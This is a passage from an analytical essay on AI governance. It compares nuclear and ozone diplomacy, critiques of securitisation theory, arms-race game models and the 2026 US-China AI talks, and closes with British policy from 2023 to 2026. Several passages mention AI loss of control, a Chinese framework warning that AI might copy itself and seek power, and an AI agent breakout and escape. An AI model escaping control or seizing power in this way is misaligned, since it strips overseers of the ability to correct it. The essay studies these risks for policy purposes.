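This fits Sears's thesis well, since both governments put their own security ahead of a danger that their diplomats had described in universal terms. But it is unclear whether either government was ever committed to international control. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. They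 found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023)).

Another, more practical cause of the failure was that one side had to take the first risk, by disarming or opening itself to inspection, and neither could be sure what the other would do next. Even two leaders who cared only about humanity would have had to solve that problem.

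### Saving the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third.

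Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the parties decided to phase out CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The United States and the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War, and every other UN member eventually followed. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close in the 2060s.

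Framing ozone depletion as a threat to humanity clearly helped, since the danger was global and researchers described it that way. But self-interest also favoured cutting CFCs. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) recounts an American government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits more than a hundred times as large, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimate, the benefits to the United States would have exceeded its costs even if it had cut CFCs alone. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and was working on substitutes.

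No great power thought its survival depended on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so there was little reason to treat them as a matter of national security rather than a threat to humanity. It's also debatable whether anyone securitised the ozone layer. Governments negotiated a treaty, compared costs and benefits, and tightened the rules as the science improved, which looks more like ordinary politics done well. Superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs, because a country that gave it up could fear that a rival would use it against them.

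### How well the thesis holds up

Sears's ten cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the ten cover only six subjects, and mostly the same great powers made the decisions in all of them.

Scholars also disagree about which attempts succeeded. In *Nathan Sears*, an otherwise admiring tribute, Belfield (2023) asks whether the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) say that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons has succeeded, although Sears gave some credit to the efforts on proliferation and nuclear winter. There are so few cases that reclassifying two of them changes the pattern considerably.

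Sears's definition of failure also makes part of his argument nearly circular. He counts an attempt at macrosecuritisation as a failure when the response from states is not "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger", so it explains little to say that states left a danger in place because macrosecuritisation failed. His claim that the national framing causes the failure is more informative. Testing it would require judging how leaders framed each danger without looking at the outcome, and then comparing those judgements with the outcomes.

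The history of biological weapons makes the claim harder to defend. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty. The United States gave up its programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons. This national motive led to a safer world, at least until the Soviet Union broke the treaty.

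They think something similar could happen with AI. If the United States made its developers guard their most advanced models against Chinese theft, those models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. National securitisation is therefore most dangerous when officials treat a rival's success as the threat. When officials fear that a pathogen or an uncontrollable AI system will harm their own country, protecting the nation can also protect everyone else.

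### Why the bomb stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a paper in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears to explain why the world still has nuclear weapons. It gives two main reasons. The first is that people disagreed about the danger while the technology was new. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The second is that by the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to rely on the bomb, which made it hard to give up.

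The second reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8% and benefits from whatever peace deterrence brings. Over a century the risk is about 63%, and most of it falls on people who had no say. Every later president has the same incentive to rely on deterrence, so the policy can continue until a nuclear war happens.

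AI could follow this path if each new model brought profits or military advantages along with a small chance of disaster. The comparison is weaker if the danger from superintelligence ends once someone learns to control it, as many people expect. But control might need constant work, or might not last.

Lock-in makes early belief more important than Sears suggests. If half-convinced leaders let an industry grow around a technology, it may be too late to act by the time their successors are convinced. Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain inaction differently, arguing that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats. Leaders who see a danger as permanent have little reason to take emergency action against it.

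### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press to see how Americans describe AI as a danger. They labelled passages with 30 codes and counted how often each appeared. The code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

The combinations say more than the totals. This table shows how often some of the codes appeared together:

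| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Passages about regulation mentioned risk far more often than they mentioned an adversary, while those about military uses mentioned adversaries 18 times and never mentioned catastrophe.

Government texts varied with the job of the body that wrote them. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 11% of the codes concerned militarisation and 3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 2% and 20%. The commission's report referred to China 696 times. Most scientific texts instead presented AI as a threat to humanity. These include the statements of the International Dialogues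 on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statements call for international governance.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether the president's party explained the differences between government texts, since most of the texts that focused on threats came from Trump's first term. They found the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on government use of AI was closer to the language of risk.

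The study describes these texts well but is weak evidence of American opinion in general. Its press sample came from only CNN and the *New York Times*, and the researchers looked for government documents that already linked AI to security or risk. Long reports also contribute far more to the totals than short statements. Above all, the texts don't show what their writers believed. A security commission's job is to write about adversaries, so it would probably have done so whatever its members privately feared.

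Companies can use security language too. When the American government asked for advice on its AI plans in 2025, Amazon wrote that technological dynamism and open markets best served the country's economic and national security interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this and similar responses, and argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. Securitisation usually justifies more state power, but Amazon used it to argue for a freer market. Amazon would have had commercial reasons to want that anyway, so its response is weak evidence that fear for the nation shaped its position.

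### The 2023 extinction statement

The best-known attempt to present AI as a danger to all humanity is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it.

The statement has several of the parts that securitisation theory requires. The signatories had authority, extinction is plainly a threat to survival, and humanity is the implied referent object. But the statement doesn't demand any particular measure. A "global priority" could mean a ban, a research budget or a committee. That helped people who disagreed about policy to sign, and let the heads of AI companies sign without promising to change anything.

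The statement seems best described as an unfinished securitising move, because it names a danger but leaves others to choose the response. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat-based macrosecuritisation, since it names extinction and invokes nuclear war. But under their scheme, a threat-based text justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy or unconstrained action, and the statement calls only for mitigating a risk.

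Some of the audience accepted the danger. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning, but the EU's AI Act regulated the most capable models without suspending normal politics. *Apocalyptic imaginaries* finds a similar tendency in debates about military AI and nuclear weapons, where apocalyptic language increasingly accompanies efforts to manage risks and limit the spread of weapons rather than disarmament or preventive bans.

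### "Situational Awareness" and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm, chose the nation rather than humanity as the referent object. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the American government would end up running a national project to build it. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". In his account, China was the threat, the United States and the wider "free world" needed protection, and the national project was the extraordinary measure.

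Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously, and winning the race was part of his safety plan. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, perhaps by spending an extra six months on alignment at the critical moment, while a lead of a month or two would not.

In a detailed critique published that summer, existential risk researcher Gideon Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three described a race with China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who thank Futerman for comments on their work, likewise classify the essay as national securitisation.

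Futerman mainly objected that Aschenbrenner presented a choice as a forecast. He argued that if American officials believed a race was inevitable, they would start one, and China would respond. Drawing on Sears, he also argued that framing dangers this way had a poor record. He thought Aschenbrenner's reasoning was circular because it dismissed a pause to justify the race and then used the race to dismiss a pause.

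He also argued that a government planning to use its lead for safety would have to persuade its officials that national survival depended on speed, and later persuade the same people to slow down. Officials might not recognise a comfortable lead, just as Cold War Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents, as Aschenbrenner suggested, a rival might attack American data centres before the system was ready. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal to deter such attacks with credible threats of retaliation, though deterrence may be less reliable when a country expects to lose everything by waiting.

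One reader who replied to Futerman thought he had shown that Aschenbrenner ignored the alternatives, but not that they were better. Another said Futerman relied heavily on Sears and never explained why securitising AI on humanity's behalf was feasible. Futerman answered that he relied on Sears's case studies rather than on Sears's authority. He also thought agreement might be easier than in 1946, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and neither side can be sure of winning.

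The reader who objected to the reliance on Sears also expected Trump to return to office, and thought that national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. Futerman replied that giving up on humanity securitisation was no reason to support national securitisation, since ordinary regulation was still possible. The reader was right about the election, and national security practitioners expressed worry in the September 2026 survey, which suggests that such officials might listen.

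Futerman's objection to Aschenbrenner's reasoning is persuasive. But Futerman's historical argument is only as strong as Sears's ten cases, and he too needs other countries to cooperate.

It's hard to tell whether *Situational Awareness* changed policy. In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation resembled the essay's central idea, but the commission's job is to warn Congress about Chinese competition, so it might have recommended the same thing without Aschenbrenner's essay. Showing the essay's influence would take evidence such as a draft that cited it or a member who changed position after reading it.

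### Who would act for humanity

Choosing humanity as the referent object, the thing to be protected, has its own dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in response to Sears that any group claiming to protect humanity must first decide what humanity is and what it needs. The result could be a "global security elite" that presents the interests of powerful countries as everyone's. Past governments have justified wars and conquest in the name of civilisation.

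They also worry about combining the language of risk with emergency powers, because risks, unlike threats, never run out. A threat has a direct and looming cause, so a government can in principle defeat it and give the powers back. As an extreme example, they cite Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation.

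This objection applies to real proposals, such as Scher and colleagues' treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide system of inspections. The Kenyan or Indonesian government could reasonably ask who would oversee the inspectors, and whether the two leaders would obey their own rules. Sears shared some of this concern. In correspondence that Belfield quotes, he admitted to "papering-over difference" between people in his own work in order to speak of humanity.

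Power is also unevenly spread without global rules. A few companies already control the most capable models, and a secret national project could concentrate power even more than a treaty that many governments help to run. Hobson and Corry's objection is therefore a stronger argument for giving smaller countries a vote and setting an end date for emergency powers than for avoiding global rules.

Some theorists think that governments can have a duty to securitise. *When is securitization morally required* limits that duty to a form of last resort, when plausible and less harmful alternatives have already failed. This is a sensible safeguard for most dangers, but it's hard to apply to superintelligence, because the failure of the alternatives might itself be the catastrophe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather bring AI risks into ordinary policymaking over time, through transparent and standardised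 risk management. That approach depends on having enough time and on rival governments trusting one another, and someone who expects superintelligence within a few years is likely to doubt both.

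## Arms-race reasoning: fear of a rival as a reason to build

A government that distrusts its rivals may decide that the safest course is to build superintelligence before they do. Arms-race reasoning is the argument that one must build a dangerous technology because a rival would otherwise build it first. For superintelligence, it goes like this:

1. If our country doesn't build superintelligence, a rival will.
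2. The first country to have it will gain decisive power over the rest.
3. The rival's victory would be a catastrophe.
4. A lead for our country lowers the total risk of catastrophe.
5. Our country should therefore build superintelligence first.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 holds only if a rival is both able and determined to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to build it, although Americans often talk as if China were already racing to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that critics of a halt point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's ambition does not show that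 the Chinese government shares it, though the government could adopt it. Futerman warned in his critique of Aschenbrenner that acting on premise 1 could also make it true.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that premise 2 requires superintelligence to bring a sudden jump in military power and defeat nuclear deterrents. If its advantages built up gradually, other countries could keep pace, steal the technology or interfere. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even superintelligence.

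Premise 3 depends on how a rival's victory compares with the other possible outcomes. A rival's victory could be terrible and still much less bad than extinction, because people might eventually recover from it. Katzke and Futerman add that an American victory could also end American democracy, since the few people in charge of the system would have decisive power over everyone else. That risk reduces the benefit of beating the rival.

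Premise 4 is the hardest to satisfy. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer choice. Holding back would be safer if the chance of China going ahead alone were under 10%, or if hurrying raised the American risk above 20%.

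### When racing is the dominant strategy

A strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. A country scores 10 if it wins, −10 if its rival wins and 0 if both hold back. If both race, they have equal chances of winning but lose points for the effort, so each scores −2 on average.

Racing also risks loss of control, which hurts both countries equally. Suppose its probability is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do, because competition leaves less time for safety work. If a country gives loss of control a score of −100, its expected score from racing alone is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1.

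| What happens | Loss of control ignored | Loss of control scores −100 | Loss of control scores −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The country races alone | 10 | −1 | −11 |
| Only its rival races | −10 | −19 | −29 |
| Both race | −2 | −16.7 | −31.7 |

If both countries ignore the risk of losing control of AI, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Against a cautious rival, a country gets 10 by racing and 0 by holding back. Against a racing rival, it gets −2 by racing and −10 by holding back. So both race and get −2 each, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither raced, making this a prisoner's dilemma.

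At −100, a country does best by copying its rival, which makes this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. At −200, a country does best by holding back whatever its rival does, since joining the race would only add to the danger.

With these probabilities, racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does, until it considers loss of control about nine times as bad as the rival's victory. Above about 15 times, it should hold back whatever the rival does. The probabilities are the same in the last two columns, so governments with the same p(doom) could still face different strategic situations.

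Both countries also have to share the fear. If the rival ignores the risk of losing control, it will race anyway, and a country in the −100 column will reluctantly join it. Even if both are afraid, each has to believe that the other is. In the −100 column, a country should hold back only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will too.

Roussel and colleagues analyse a more detailed game, in which one country may be ahead of the other. They find that racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. A leading country that fears catastrophe may pause while the other races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. A pause becomes easier to sustain if winning matters less, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

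They also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. But most of their evidence comes from experts' statements and opinion polls, and the game depends on what national leaders believe. Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about extinction.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety *n* competing teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

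A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can just beat it by cutting its own safety to about *s* − Δ, which is also the score it can then expect. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To make the challenge not worth the danger, the leader has to lower its own safety to

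*s* = Δ/*e*

or stay at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.9 runs a 10% risk of disaster, and one who is ahead by only 0.3 runs a 70% risk.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
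|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Information about rivals' capabilities raises the danger because teams that know they are in a close race take more risks. When *μ* is 2, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so two teams without that information can both be fully careful. Once they can see each other's capabilities, the leader stays careful only if it is far enough ahead.

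Complete ignorance about capabilities is always safest in the model, but developers test their own systems, so they can hardly return to it. The more realistic change, from knowing one's own capability to knowing everyone's, adds only nine percentage points to the danger in the first row, and it reduces the danger when enmity is low, as in the second row. Reducing enmity helps in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so through shared technology, joint projects and agreed aims. They admit that secrecy about capabilities could hinder the trust this requires.

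### The German bomb and the missile gap

The Manhattan Project began with a reasonable fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting at German interest. But in 1942, the year the American project began in earnest, German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to arrive in time to affect the war and kept their programme small.

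In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose no longer applied, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

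Fear of a German bomb clearly helped to start the Manhattan Project. After that fear faded, the war with Japan, the money already spent and rivalry with the Soviet Union all gave officials reasons to finish it. A government that began building superintelligence out of fear of China might likewise continue after learning that China was not racing.

The Manhattan Project's physicists also had to consider whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. His colleagues' calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

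The missile gap was an American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was ahead.

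Kennedy's government nevertheless expanded the American force, which came to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Many historians think the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for its weakness.

Better information would have reduced the pressure on the Americans to build, because they wrongly believed that they were falling behind. This only appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who compare accurate knowledge with ignorance rather than with false belief. Accurate information reassures a country when its rival is weaker than expected, but may alarm it when the race turns out to be close.

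Both cases show that a government can race against an opponent that has given up or fallen behind, but not that governments usually exaggerate their rivals' progress. In September 1949, weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for one. China's AI companies do build capable models, so a mistake about China today would more likely concern its intentions. Bombs and missiles also couldn't act against the country that built them, so a country that won a race it had entered by mistake could at least keep control of its weapons.

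### American chip export controls

A government can try to stay ahead of a rival by slowing it down, as the United States did on 7 October 2022 when it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said China could use such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the month before that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. None of these stated aims concerned losing control of AI.

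The US government tightened its chip export rules in October 2023, after the chipmaker Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just within the limits. In December 2025, Trump loosened the rules by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

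Selling China powerful chips for a share of the revenue is an odd policy for a government that considers a Chinese victory catastrophic. Defenders of the policy can say that sales keep China dependent on American technology, but Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind.

The formula *s* = Δ/*e* helps explain why people who fear losing control of AI disagree about export controls. Controls that widen the leader's lead, Δ, give it more room for safety. But if they also make each side more afraid of the other's victory, *e* rises too, and if both doubled, the leader would be no more careful than before. A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety, and Futerman's doubts about that apply here too.

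### Deterring a race with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose deterrence. They argue that a country would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival nearing AI dominance. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go on to bomb data centres. If every power expects this, they reason, none can gain by racing for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

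"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the major powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance, because each could sabotage a rival's project, and it wants to make this deterrence more stable. It recommends that governments explain which projects would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing. It also recommends keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

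The proposal accounts for a danger that enthusiasts for racing tend to ignore, that the other side can attack before the race is over. But it depends on each country judging the other's progress correctly. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Outsiders might not see an improvement in algorithms at all. Nuclear deterrence lets a country wait until it has been attacked, but under this proposal it would have to strike based on an estimate. Such a policy would have made the mistaken American belief in a missile gap much more dangerous.

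### Katzke and Futerman's case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman treat the same prospect of attack as a reason not to race. They accept premise 2 for the sake of argument, then argue that if Chinese spies could steal the technology, the United States would have no lead. If the spies couldn't, China would have more reason to attack the American project before it finished.

Premise 2 also implies that loss of control would be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every army could defeat its maker's army too. For its advantage to be decisive, the system's abilities would probably have to grow too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

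This objection is strong against someone who believes that superintelligence would be decisive and that a long lead would make it safe. Someone who expects slower progress can avoid the objection, but only by weakening premise 2, which also weakens much of the reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a "trust dilemma", their term for the coordination game above. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its rival scores 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will, compared with 70% in the earlier example. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. This inference depends heavily on the scores, which nobody knows how to measure.

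They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because such a project would need enormous, visible data centres. They concede this could change if developers spread training across many sites or learned to do it with far fewer chips. But companies train commercial models in very large data centres too, so a satellite photograph would not show what a centre was for.

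### China's stated view

Chinese official documents describe loss of control as a danger. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's government issued in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

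The framework is guidance rather than law, and the Chinese government also has other aims. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government can sincerely want both safety and AI leadership, as some American officials do. The safety documents are evidence against the claim that Beijing ignores the danger, but they can't show how much growth or military power it would give up to avoid it.

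### The US-China talks of late 2026

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, he and Trump rejected calls to slow AI development (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, 2026). But they agreed to set up the warning channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

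The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the talks are specifically about superintelligence. The White House said both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side made clear what would count as an incident or what a warning would have to contain. A breakout like the one that hit Hugging Face might count as an incident, or it might seem too embarrassing to report.

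Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests could make both sides safer without revealing how capable their best models are. Sharing results would reveal more, which could help or harm depending on how close and how hostile the race is.

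Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that competition over AI would not affect this. In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese state news agency's report on the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), did not mention a military agreement. It said that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

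Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), and the dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). A warning channel could still prevent one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an enemy attack. But it requires very little of either government, and neither has promised to build anything more slowly.

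## How Britain turned warnings into institutions, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the United States and China, Britain can't imagine winning a race to superintelligence, and its governments have mostly tried to study the danger and bring the competitors together. Since 2023 they have created a research institute, hosted a summit and proposed an international agreement, but have passed no law on the most capable AI models.

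### The warnings of spring 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a plan for AI that left regulation to existing bodies and contained little about catastrophe. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The taskforce's original job was largely to help Britain build and use such models.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Six days later all three executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about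 a race to "God-like AI". By the autumn his team was testing models for dangerous capabilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the Downing Street meeting, where, Sunak recalled, the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. The meeting can't fully explain the institute's origin, because the £100 million came a month earlier. The warnings explain much better how the money was eventually used. They came before the change of purpose, and the meeting and Hogarth's appointment connect them to it.

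### The Bletchley Park summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to share research and meet again, and Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report on the risks.

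The declaration set no limits on anyone. Leading companies also agreed to voluntary government testing of their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that some had not yet allowed it.

More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter, saying that technology companies dominated it while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in London that day that losing health care because of a faulty algorithm is existential for the person affected. People who feared extinction complained that the declaration restrained nobody. Both complaints seem fair, since a summit can neglect present harms and still do little about future ones.

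Sunak took a modest political risk in holding the Bletchley summit. He invited China over objections from his own party, including from former prime minister Liz Truss, and spent time on an issue that few voters ranked highly when an election was about a year away. He also wanted Britain to look like a leader in technology after leaving the EU. But an investment conference could have served that purpose, so his choice to bring governments together to discuss catastrophe is reasonable evidence that the warnings had influenced him.

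They didn't persuade Sunak to legislate. In a speech the week before the summit, he said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand. That lack of understanding was, on his argument, a reason both to fund research and to put off rules.

### The bill that did not come

The Labour Party won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The new government's first legislative programme mentioned such a law but included no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would follow in 2025, but none did.

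By then Donald Trump had won the American election, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer had made economic growth his priority. In January 2025 his government adopted a plan to spread AI through the economy and attract data centres. The Guardian reported in February that ministers had delayed the bill to align with Trump's administration. That September, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain during Trump's state visit.

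Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice-President JD Vance had criticised heavy regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. By that account, the declaration did too little about the dangers of AI. Campaigners suspected that Britain was following Washington, and the government may have had both reasons.

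Three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so people worried about discrimination lost more from the change than those worried about extinction. Kyle wrote in a 2025 letter about the institute that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, although some people took the new name to mean that ministers had stopped worrying about loss of control.

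The stated belief in catastrophic risk therefore outlasted the bill. Acting on it through law had become harder because the American president was hostile to regulation and the British government wanted American investment.

### Parliament, Cooper and the talk of a ban

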